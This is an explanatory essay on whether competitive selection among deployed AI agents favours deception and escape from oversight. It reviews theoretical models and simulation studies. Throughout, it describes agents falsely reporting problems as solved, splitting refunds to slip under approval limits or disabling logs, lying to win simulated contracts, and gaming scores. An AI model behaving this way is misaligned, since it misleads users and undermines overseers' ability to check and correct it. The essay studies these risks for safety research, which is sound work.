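# Observable traces of selection among deployed AI agents

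## What does selection among deployed AI agents mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence from its user, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Companies deploy many versions of agents at once, and these versions compete for users and money. People keep and copy the ones that do well and drop the others, so the mix of agents in use changes, and their typical behaviour may change too. Biologists call this kind of process selection. It is an open question whether selection among agents leaves traces in records of adoption, usage and revenue, and whether it favours agents that deceive people or escape human oversight.

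Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent under three prompts. A prompt is the set of standing instructions that a language model reads before each conversation. The agent serves 200 customers under each prompt for a quarter. Under prompt B, 84 percent of customers renew their subscriptions, compared with 80 percent under A and 79 percent under C. The company drops A and C and copies prompt B into its billing and onboarding products.

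Each of the three is a *variant*, a distinguishable version of an agent with a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, surrounding software and permissions. The prompt is part of the variant's *configuration*, which the company can change without retraining the model. A *trait* is a measurable behaviour of a variant. One trait that the company never looked at is how often the agent tells a customer that a problem is solved when it isn't. Suppose this happens on 4 percent of failed tasks under A, 9 percent under B and 5 percent under C. If failed tasks are split evenly among the three, the average is 6 percent. Once only B remains, the average rises to 9 percent, even though nobody edited a prompt to make the agent less truthful and prompt B works exactly as it did before.

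False reports of this kind are *deception* if they help win the renewals. Deception here means any behaviour, whether or not it is intentional, that gives a user or evaluator a false belief that benefits the agent's score, sales or continued use.

### Variation, inheritance and differing success

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual test for selection in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ, those differences must correlate with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that matter for survival and reproduction. The test does not require genes. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that many product markets pass it because products vary, new ones mostly descend from old ones, and buyers decide which lineages continue.

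Variation among agents comes from edited prompts and settings, new tools or a change of model. Inheritance happens through copied files and through successor models that developers build from earlier ones. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights) among the things that can persist from one agent to the next. Variants differ in success when their use grows at different rates. A variant's *fitness* is the rate at which its share of use, including use of its copies and successors, grows or shrinks.

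Fitness in this sense differs from usefulness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) presents a theoretical model of programs that write their own successors. In that model, the number of descendants determines the course of evolution when fitness and usefulness diverge. Successful commercial agents are copied largely because they make money. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), running AI systems earn revenue and attention, which can pay for more of them.

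Inheritance is probably the condition least reliably met in practice. A company can copy a file perfectly without copying the behaviour. The false reassurance that prompt B produces might depend on the kind of question a support desk receives, and it could vanish in the billing product. Boudry and Friederich raise the separate problem that companies borrow from competitors, so a trait can pass between product lines that share no ancestor. The more often this happens, the less a family tree of products explains. They treat Lewontin's conditions as minimum requirements that a population can meet to varying degrees, and they consider AI development far from the textbook biological case.

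### Who selects

The company in the example is an operator, a business that builds an agent on a model and offers it to others. Its customers also select when they cancel or switch. Developers select when they retire a model or choose which one to build on, and platforms select when they set a default or rank the agents in a marketplace. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators, who can ban a system. Agents may also select as they begin to choose tools and other agents to work with. Hammond and colleagues suggest using simulations to test whether AI systems with a wide choice of partners systematically prefer some over others.

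These selectors rely on different information, and none has complete information. Boudry and Friederich cite Darwin's distinction between methodical and unconscious selection. A breeder who mates dogs for docility selects methodically. A breeder who keeps favourite animals also changes the breed, but without planning to, which Darwin called unconscious selection. In the wild nobody chooses, and selection is blind. The support company selected methodically for renewals and, if the false reassurance helped produce them, unconsciously for false reassurance too.

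Researchers disagree about how reassuring human control over selection should be. In a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classes the selection methods of current AI development as breeding, since humans define the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reply in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can still go wrong, because evaluators judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and are unlikely to catch rare catastrophic failures. The support example suggests that even a common fault can survive if nobody measures it.

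### Processes that resemble selection

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error in training. Hammond and colleagues count it as a selection pressure, the most salient one in building today's most powerful systems, though they also compare it to the growth of a single organism. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes the two more sharply, treating a training run as development and selection as something that happens among finished models that people copy, deploy or abandon. This distinction suits deployment data better, because training changes what one model does, whereas selection changes how much of the total work each variant gets.

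Deliberate redesign can produce the same averages without selection. If engineers had rewritten all three prompts to sound more confident, false reports might have risen under all three while each prompt kept its third of the customers. In real products, redesign and selection usually occur together. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from, as Boudry and Friederich note, so customers or managers can select among prompts that engineers deliberately rewrote.

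The shares of variants can also change by chance, for reasons unrelated to their traits, which is called *random drift*. If all three prompts had the same true renewal rate of 80 percent and 200 customers each, the highest observed rate would still exceed the lowest by nearly five percentage points on average. The company saw a gap of five points, so it may well have promoted prompt B because of luck. The rate of false reports rose from 6 to 9 percent whether or not luck decided the promotion, so a rise in a bad trait is not enough to establish selection for it.

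Hammond and colleagues also warn, in a footnote, against equating selection pressure with competitive pressure, which can exist where adaptation is impossible. For example, two vendors might fight a price war while their contracts require both to leave their agents unchanged for a year. If customers can't switch during that year either, the population of agents stays the same despite the competition.

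### What gets selected

Dalla Riva argues that the unit of selection is the whole trained model together with its lineage, meaning the successors that developers derive from it by further training, by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or by reusing its recipe. His argument holds only if descendants inherit substantial structure, lineages differ, successful lineages are more likely to be copied or built upon, and success depends on the performance of the whole model. The last condition matters most for deception, because a buyer who wants a model's coding skill has to take its flattery as well. Biologists call it *hitchhiking* when a trait spreads because it is bundled with a favored one.

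He considers the assumptions more plausible for the small models in his laboratory experiments than for commercial markets. They fail if a model's success depends heavily on which rivals are present, if users' tasks change quickly, or if engineers change the goal.

Agents add a further complication because many variants share one model. Selection among the three support prompts cannot remove a fault that comes from the model and appears equally under all of them. If the developer retires that model, every prompt built on it may suddenly behave differently. Selection can therefore act on prompts and on model lineages at the same time, and a count of winners at one level may miss changes at the other.

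Measuring selection also requires choosing what to count as an individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* defines an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so population size measures computing power rather than the number of deployed models. A heavily used variant therefore counts for more than a thousand idle ones, which seems right if the concern is which variants people encounter.

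### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three ways a population's behavior can change and calculates how fast each one works. Its results come from a mathematical model and simulations, not from deployment data.

- **Darwinian change:** every lineage keeps its behaviour and only the shares move, as when the company picks among three fixed prompts.
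- **Lamarckian change:** variants also learn, and pass on what they have learned. A support agent might write notes into a memory file that the next version starts from.
- **Agent-directed change:** the agent also generates modified versions of itself and decides how many to try. An evaluator picks the best, which then learns further.

In the model, the environment switches at random between two states, and each state rewards a different action. A lineage grows fastest when it mixes the two actions in proportion to how often each state occurs. Lo and Zhao shift the frequency of one state from 40 to 60 percent, when one individual in 10,000 already has the new best mix and everyone else has the old one. They count the generations until the growth lost to outdated behaviour falls to 1 percent of its starting level. Darwinian change takes about 145 generations. Lamarckian change takes 22 if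 learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. Agent-directed change takes 6.2 if each generation has a single trial version, which can close at most half the gap before learning begins.

The difference comes from a simple identity:

*population's gap from the best behaviour = share of the outdated lineage × that lineage's own gap*

Darwinian selection can reduce only the outdated lineage's share of the population. The better lineage starts so rare that, with these numbers, it needs about 115 generations to reach half the population. Learning shrinks the outdated lineage's own gap, so that lineage can catch up without being replaced. After 22 generations about a tenth of the gap is left, and because lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, only about 1 percent of the loss remains.

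Darwinian change shows up as shifts in agents' shares of use. The other two kinds of change can transform what an agent does under the same product name while its share hardly moves, so adoption figures alone would not reveal them. They may also be more natural for software. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presenting the paper by Müller and colleagues, stresses that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

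However, a lineage can adapt quickly towards the wrong behaviour. When the evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model has a slightly wrong target, extra search brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, and its measured performance improves throughout. Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population in the model, though very slowly if the wrong target is close to the right one. This works because a lineage with the right behaviour exists and outgrows the other. In a market, the agents that sell are the ones that spread, so if false reassurance persuades customers to renew, the same process would favour it.

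### Less oversight by choice, and resistance by the agent

"Escaping oversight" could describe the spread of two different things. A *low-oversight configuration* is a setup in which people approve or check fewer of the agent's actions. For example, the support company might let its agent issue refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone. A person made that choice and can reverse it. *Oversight resistance* is behaviour by the agent that makes it harder to inspect, correct or stop. For example, the agent might split a $300 refund into four payments to stay under the limit, or switch off the log that records them.

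Agents that act without human approval can become common even if none of them resist oversight, because approvals are slow and customers dislike waiting. This would be visible in permission settings. Detecting resistance requires evidence of what agents do when someone tries to check or stop them. The two can interact, since an agent that nobody checks can more easily resist unnoticed.

### Where the question comes from

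People have speculated about evolving machines since at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler published "Darwin Among the Machines". The current debate owes much to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed selection pressures among seven risk factors in systems of many interacting agents. They expected that selection by developers and users, who replace agents based on how well they perform after deployment, could become more important in future. They also said that developing methods to measure and shape what AI systems can do and tend to do under such pressures is an important open problem.

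They saw one advantage over biology, that researchers can test their models of selection sooner because software changes quickly. But these tests require records of descent. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep such records for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries and deployment configurations. For the support company, such a record would show that the billing and onboarding agents both descend from prompt B.

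## Why might competition favour agents that deceive or escape oversight?

The support company promoted prompt B for its renewal rate and never looked at how often the agent told customers that an unsolved problem was solved. Nothing in that story guarantees that the false reports helped. The worry that competition favours deceptive or unsupervised agents needs a more general argument, with four premises:

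1. The people who choose among agents see results, such as renewals, ratings and test scores, and mostly don't see the traits behind them.
2. Deception improves the results they see.
3. Oversight costs time and money.
4. Copies and successors inherit the traits of the agents they come from.

If all four hold, deceptive variants and low-oversight configurations should both gain share, whether or not anyone wants them to. These are two separate arguments that share a premise about inheritance. Deception could spread even if oversight took no time or money. A manager may know exactly which approvals a setting removes and choose it for that reason, so low-oversight configurations could spread without anyone holding a false belief.

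Each premise can fail, with different consequences. If the support company read a sample of failed conversations every month, for example, it would know that it was choosing between 84 percent renewals with many false reports and 80 percent with fewer. It might still prefer prompt B, but it would no longer be overlooking the false reports.

Deception may also fail to improve results. Customers who are falsely told that a fault is fixed often find out, and if they cancel when it returns, prompt B is winning despite its false reports. Such reports could still spread by hitchhiking or drift, but we would have no reason to expect them to become more common in one market after another.

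Oversight sometimes saves a company at least as much as it costs. If the person who approves refunds catches enough mistaken ones to cover their wages, the company gains nothing by dropping the approval step. Selection also has less lasting effect if traits carry over poorly from one agent to its successor. A new model running under prompt B might stop making false reports altogether, so deception could build up only between one model release and the next.

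### Hendrycks's version

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) was the first paper to state the argument in full. The argument is conceptual and concerns future agents. The paper illustrates it with a fictional scenario and contains no data on deployed agents. It combines two claims, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens safety measures. "Selfish" here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

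Competition may favour deception because a product is more likely to sell if it appears useful, whether or not it is. People who try to reward a system for true answers can reward only the answers they believe to be true. When they are mistaken, the system does better by agreeing with them.

Hendrycks also expects agents with weaker rules to outperform agents with stricter ones. A company might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", so that the agent keeps all its existing options and gains some profitable ones. This advantage is not guaranteed, because an agent with more options can also misjudge them, and a customer who can verify that a rule is in force may pay extra for it.

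In the fictional scenario, oversight disappears gradually. Staff check the agent's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company removes the checks to save money. But a company that sees only results can't tell whether the agent made few mistakes or the staff failed to notice them.

To explain why agents themselves would resist oversight, Hendrycks adds a survival argument. People will more often switch off a system that is simple to switch off than one so tied into daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. Systems of the second kind therefore accumulate, even if neither kind plans anything or misleads anyone.

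Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose explicit rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that even their developers don't fully understand. That history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show them favouring deception.

### A market with imperfect inspection

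*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents an economic model of a related problem. Firms run machines on a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine's software contains a number, *h*. The machine turns its first *h* units of output into copies of itself and the rest into goods for people. Humans decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

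In the efficient version of this economy, every machine makes exactly one replacement (*h* = 1) and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. If a copying error produces a few machines with a slightly higher *h*, whether they spread depends on what buyers can observe.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price. When machines that copy themselves too much have a price of zero, firms earn nothing from the extra copies and give those machines less electricity, so they never outgrow the others. Transparency doesn't guarantee this protection, because the faster copiers would still spread if every type happened to sell at the same price.

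If buyers can't read the software at all, all machines sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. Any machine with *h* above 1 then multiplies faster than the rest. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

One might expect good but imperfect inspection to land somewhere in between. In the model it doesn't. Buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made, off by at most *a* in either direction. A machine that over-copies stands out only if its reading exceeds 1 + *a*, the highest that a normal machine could produce. Even if buyers destroyed all its copies whenever that happened, its numbers would multiply in each generation by at least

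*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is *x* or less. This is the number of copies multiplied by the chance that the reading looks normal.

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in the readings follow a triangular distribution from −0.1 to 0.1, so small errors are more likely than large ones. A machine that makes 1 percent too many copies then has a 0.5 percent chance of an abnormal reading. Its numbers multiply by at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads. A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies has a 12.5 percent chance of an abnormal reading, and its minimum growth factor drops to about 0.92. The advantage rises in proportion to the excess, but the risk of detection rises with its square, so a small enough excess always gives a net advantage. More precise readings only reduce the size of the excess that can spread. Ely and Szentes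 prove that with any imperfection at all, the only stable outcome is again the one without consumption.

The result establishes the direction of change but not its speed. At a factor of 1.005, the over-copying machines would need roughly 930 generations to go from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The proof also depends on large errors becoming vanishingly rare near the limit. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the 1 percent excess would carry a 5 percent risk of detection and a guaranteed factor of only 0.96, so the proof would fail. Buyers in the model also judge each machine on a single reading. A buyer who averaged readings across a product line could notice an excess that no single reading reveals.

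Deployed agents mostly differ from these machines, because companies copy the agents, and the machines divert output without misleading anyone in words. The point about inspection seems most likely to apply to deployed agents too. The support company would surely notice if false reports jumped from 4 percent of failed tasks to 40, but it could easily miss a rise from 4 to 5 percent. That smaller rise would be profitable if it brought in even a few renewals.

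### Deception as a component of fitness

Kenneth Harris of University College London builds persuasion into the model itself in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness, and it has two parts:

*fitness = contribution of real capability + contribution of deceiving evaluators*

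Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of at most 10 points from capability and at most 3 from deception. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, the population's average fitness climbs to the highest reachable total, which here is 13. Both contributions must then climb to their maximum, because a shortfall in either would leave the total below 13.

An honest lineage with full capability stays at 10. Its deceptive rival multiplies 1.3 times as fast in each generation, so if the two start out equal in number, the rival is almost 14 times as numerous after ten generations. The problem could be hard to notice because real capability rises throughout, and users would correctly see agents getting better at their jobs.

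The proof needs several assumptions:

- **Addition:** the two contributions simply add up.
- **Independence:** a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors, so every combination of capability and deception is reachable.
- **A ceiling:** fitness can't grow without limit.
- **Locked copies:** every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that reproduces itself unchanged from then on. Without a condition of this kind, average fitness need not rise at all.

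Locked copies seem the easiest of these to accept for commercial software, since companies can keep using an old release. Independence is more doubtful. If every point gained from deception reduced capability by two points, the best total would be 10, with no deception. Perhaps deception does reduce capability in this way, for instance because an agent that hides its failures gives its developers less to learn from.

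Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of their code, and any adjustment by AIs and people to each other's behaviour, so the evaluators in the model never learn. If real evaluators get better at spotting deception, it will contribute less than the 3 points in the model, and if they start to penalise it, its contribution will turn negative.

One possible remedy under the model is to allocate computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task, with no human judge. A program then gains nothing by misleading evaluators, because no evaluator's opinion affects its share. Selection no longer favours that kind of deception, but it doesn't work against it either, so a deceptive habit could persist by chance or because it accompanies a useful skill.

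Programs can still score well without doing the intended task. Hendrycks describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and it outscored agents that followed the course. The game computed the score automatically, so the agent did not deceive a judge, but anyone who chose a racing agent by those scores would still have been misled about what it could do.

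*Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a similar drift towards deception in simulated bidding. In both formal models, though, the selectors by assumption can't fully see what they are selecting and don't learn. The main objection to Hendrycks is that real selectors are much more capable than that.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions cover any kind of selection, including deliberate selection by people. They think Hendrycks starts from this broad definition but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

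Dogs are the main counterexample offered to the claim that variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction lead to selfishness. All three are present in dogs, but breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. The result is close to the opposite of selfishness. An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. People have similar control over AI systems, and they can weed out those that show signs of deceit. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o.

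Competition does not necessarily undo this control. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competing providers would cut corners. On this view, competition strengthens whatever buyers, regulators and courts reward, which can include safety.

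Selectors also don't need to understand how a system works internally. Breeders shaped animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. Boudry and Friederich therefore don't accept that modern AI's opacity makes selection blind, although they agree that it makes control harder.

They also argue that an agent that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so selection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without designers noticing and responding at any stage, and they know of no good reason to expect that. This is a strong reply to stories about scheming agents, but a weaker one to the false reports under prompt B, which require no hidden motive and which nobody at the company was measuring.

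Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. In a later restatement, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. That control can be partial, as with house cats, most of which choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete.

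The analogy with breeding is weakest for traits that breeders cannot see. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's observation that "Man can act only on external and visible characters." A dog that bites is easy to notice, and so is an airliner that crashes. Boudry and Friederich's own example of potatoes is less reassuring, because varieties sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. An agent's false report can also go unnoticed, since the customer may never learn that anything went wrong.

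### Success without selfishness

The word "selfish" can also mislead, because an agent can spread well without treating anyone badly. Parents spread their genes by caring for their children, and few people would call that selfish. Similarly, people breed cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears, and Boudry and Friederich argue that it adds nothing to say the dogs' genes produce those ears to manipulate people into breeding more of them. A support agent, too, might win renewals because it admits failures promptly and customers come to trust it.

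Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough to include an AI that automates a task and puts people out of work, even if it has no concept of a human. By that definition many ordinary successful products are selfish, so the spread of selfish agents would be weak evidence that agents mislead people. The traits worth measuring are the narrower ones, deception and resistance to oversight.

### What people choose under pressure

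In an appendix, Hendrycks responds to the comparison with breeding by arguing that people nominally in charge often have little real choice. They select what keeps them competitive in the short term, which may be far from what they would ideally want. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. A company that breeds unselfish agents may lose to one that doesn't. Once many businesses depend on an agent, replacing it may be as impractical as shutting down the internet to build a more secure one.

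He also says that critics who accept that selection will occur but expect it to be weak would have to show that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents and that competition will be limited. Boudry and Friederich don't need to show any of this, because they accept that selection may be strong and dispute its direction.

I find it hard to award either side the general argument.

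Competitive pressure made airlines safer but AI systems less transparent, so pressure alone doesn't determine which traits succeed. Much depends on whether customers can detect a fault and whether they leave when they find one.

When the dispute continued in 2026, Müller and colleagues noted that Boudry agrees that uncontrolled AI evolution is a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They responded with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting before the evidence is in, but does not specify what that evidence would look like.

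### Where the predictions differ

A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose an undetected false report raises a customer's chance of renewing by *b*, a detected one lowers it by *c*, and customers detect a share *p* of them. False reports then pay when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If an undetected false report adds 5 percentage points and a detected one subtracts 20, false reports produce a net gain on average as long as customers discover fewer than one in five.

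Customers of the support company can easily check the agent's claim that it issued a refund, because they can see whether the money arrives. But if the agent says it searched for a cheaper plan and found none, most customers will never know whether it looked. Other kinds of work also differ in how easily they can be checked. A programmer can run code against tests, whereas a client who pays for legal advice may wait years to learn whether it was sound.

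Hendrycks's argument and the domestication reply both imply that deceptive variants should grow more slowly than honest ones where buyers can easily check for deception. Where buyers can't, Hendrycks's argument implies that variants that deceive more should grow faster, other things being equal. The domestication reply implies no such advantage, provided that developers' tests, regulation and legal liability make up for the missing checks.

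The two views also imply different trends. If Hendrycks is right, companies will check less as agents go longer without a correction, even where people could check the work. Competition would then start to favour deception in that work too. If AI follows aviation, failures will lead buyers and regulators to check more, and the penalty for deception will grow.

On either view, configurations with little oversight should spread in work that can be checked, because a buyer who can test the finished product has less reason to approve every step. If they also spread in work that nobody can check afterwards, that would be harder to explain as careful domestication.

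## What happens when selection among agents is run as an experiment?

The dispute between Hendrycks and his critics depends on whether buyers catch false claims and how they respond when they do. An experimenter can control both, let agents compete for customers, keep whatever wins, and count the false statements. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, always in simulation and mostly with language models playing the customers. Some kept winning messages and some kept rewritten instructions, but very few copied the winning agents and dropped the rest.

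### Training on what wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source material. The audience was 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

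For each product, the model wrote two pitches, with written reasoning before each, and the personas chose between them. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the pitch the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. In the second, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each persona thought of the two pitches.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, using GPT-4o to flag misleading messages. In their headline results, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent rise in votes came with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, and a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation.

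The two halves of each pair use different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests, while the harms are relative increases from a low base. The sales and election pairs also combine different training runs, as the figures for each run show:

| Task and model | Training method | Win rate above 50% (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
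| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole increase comes from one of those passes. In the other two, it flagged the same share of pitches before and after training.

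The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable. Flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, and the three passes gave similar counts. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. But Llama won more likes after the same training while its disinformation fell by 29 percent.

For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. This measure misses false statements without numbers and counts figures that the model correctly added from outside the source.

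It is also doubtful that the false claims explain much of the models' success. If every flagged sales pitch from Llama had won every vote and all the others had tied, the win rate would have been 51.3 percent, because only 2.6 percent of pitches were flagged. The actual rate was 55.9 percent. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives 52.4 percent, compared with an actual 57.5 percent. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the false claims, something else about the writing accounted for most of the margin above 50 percent, and the false claims came along with it, which would make them a case of hitchhiking.

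In a test with 38 participants, people also preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the original, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This supports the simulated sales gain but not the link to deception, because the participants had no product to compare with the description.

The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average, but election disinformation did not change on average.

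All of this is training on competitive feedback. The researchers changed one model's weights rather than having customers move between fixed variants. A company would do something similar if it retrained its support agent on conversations that ended in a renewal, much as the coding-tool company Cursor trains on its users' responses.

### Letting agents rewrite their own instructions

In the bidding experiments in *Evolving Deception*, the agent's weights stay fixed while it revises a written strategy. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile of its real skills, costs and timelines. In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Bidder A would need 21 days, while Bidder B could finish in 10 but charges at least $6,500.

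GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders write. A second GPT-4o agent, the auditor, also reads the private profiles and counts false claims. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96 percent of the time.

After a session of up to five rounds, bidder A learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback and rewrites its own strategy. It does this only once, and its rival doesn't revise anything. In one condition the instructions say that the agent may misrepresent itself if that helps it win. In the other they tell it to highlight its strengths and don't mention deception. Averaged over the six models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, the results are:

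| | Deception permitted: before | After | Deception not mentioned: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 7% | 41% | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a false claim | 94% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with a false claim | 67% | 76% | 48% | 63% |

Win rates rose by different amounts across models. Qwen's rose from 12 to 56 percent with permission and from 8 to 44 percent without it. DeepSeek's rose the least without permission, from 4 to 20 percent.

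Deception was already nearly universal before any revision, so these experiments can't show it emerging in agents that started out honest. Agents did deceive in more turns after revision, and the increase was largest among those without permission to deceive. After one revision, these agents lied in almost as many turns as agents with permission had at the start.

However, wins rose about sixfold while false claims rose modestly, and the starting win rates were oddly low. They match the results of one-shot pitches in which neither bidder won more than 12 percent of the time. The client is told to choose one of the two bidders, so most of those sessions apparently ended without a winner. Bidders may have gained mainly by learning to write an offer that the client would accept at all. In the online-shop scenario, no truthful offer meets both the budget and the deadline.

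A separate set of debates between unrevised agents, covering seven pairings of models, gives a rough check on whether lying helps an agent win. Both with and without permission, the bidder that made false claims in more of its turns won the larger share of sessions in four of the seven pairings, about as many as expected by chance.

The researchers also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, using three models and ten scenarios. Strategies that encouraged deception transferred better. Qwen won all nine unfamiliar scenarios with such a strategy, but about two-thirds of them with an honesty-guided one. But the honesty-guided agents still made false claims. By the auditor's count, Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session under honest guidance, compared with about 3.7 under neutral reflection. This may be because their original instructions still permitted deception.

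*Evolving Deception* describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term biologists use for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. One rewrite by one bidder doesn't test that, because a test would have to fill a market with deceivers, add a few honest bidders and measure whether the honest ones gained share. The client can also never discover a lie, so even a tiny persuasive benefit gives liars an advantage.

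### Copying the winners

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) actually copies and replaces "models", but they are not language models. Each is a set of abstract "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for its effect on an alignment test and one for its real value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test score but does harm.

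Models with better test scores leave more copies. The expected number of copies is proportional to

*e*^(*β* × test score)

where *β* is the strength of selection. If one model leads another by 0.1 on the test, it leaves about 1.1 times as many copies at *β* = 1 and about 4.5 times as many at *β* = 15.

If copies are exact, stronger selection hardly changes the outcome. Deceptive beliefs end up at between 19.0 and 21.4 percent of all beliefs across the whole range of *β*. Selection can only favor models that were there at the start, so it has no further effect once every model descends from the same ancestor. Higher values of *β* make this happen sooner. Likewise, however strongly the support company selects among its three prompts, false reports can't rise above prompt B's 9 percent of failed tasks until somebody writes a new prompt.

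Test quality matters much more in these runs. Deceptive beliefs finish at about 35 percent when test scores are unrelated to real value, and none survive when the two match perfectly.

Mutation removes the ceiling on test scores. Eicher lets each new model swap some of its beliefs for random ones from a pool with benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. At *β* = 15, the average test score reaches 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But real value falls from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection.

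The slip is weak evidence, because a similar version without mutation produced values between −0.048 and −0.080. The growing gap between score and value is clearer evidence, but the set-up largely guarantees it. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average effect on the test, so selection for high scores favors neither. Harris's theoretical model likewise depends on a continuing supply of new designs.

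Eicher also tried some remedies. Better evaluators alone reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs alone lowered real value. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value, while scores held steady. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

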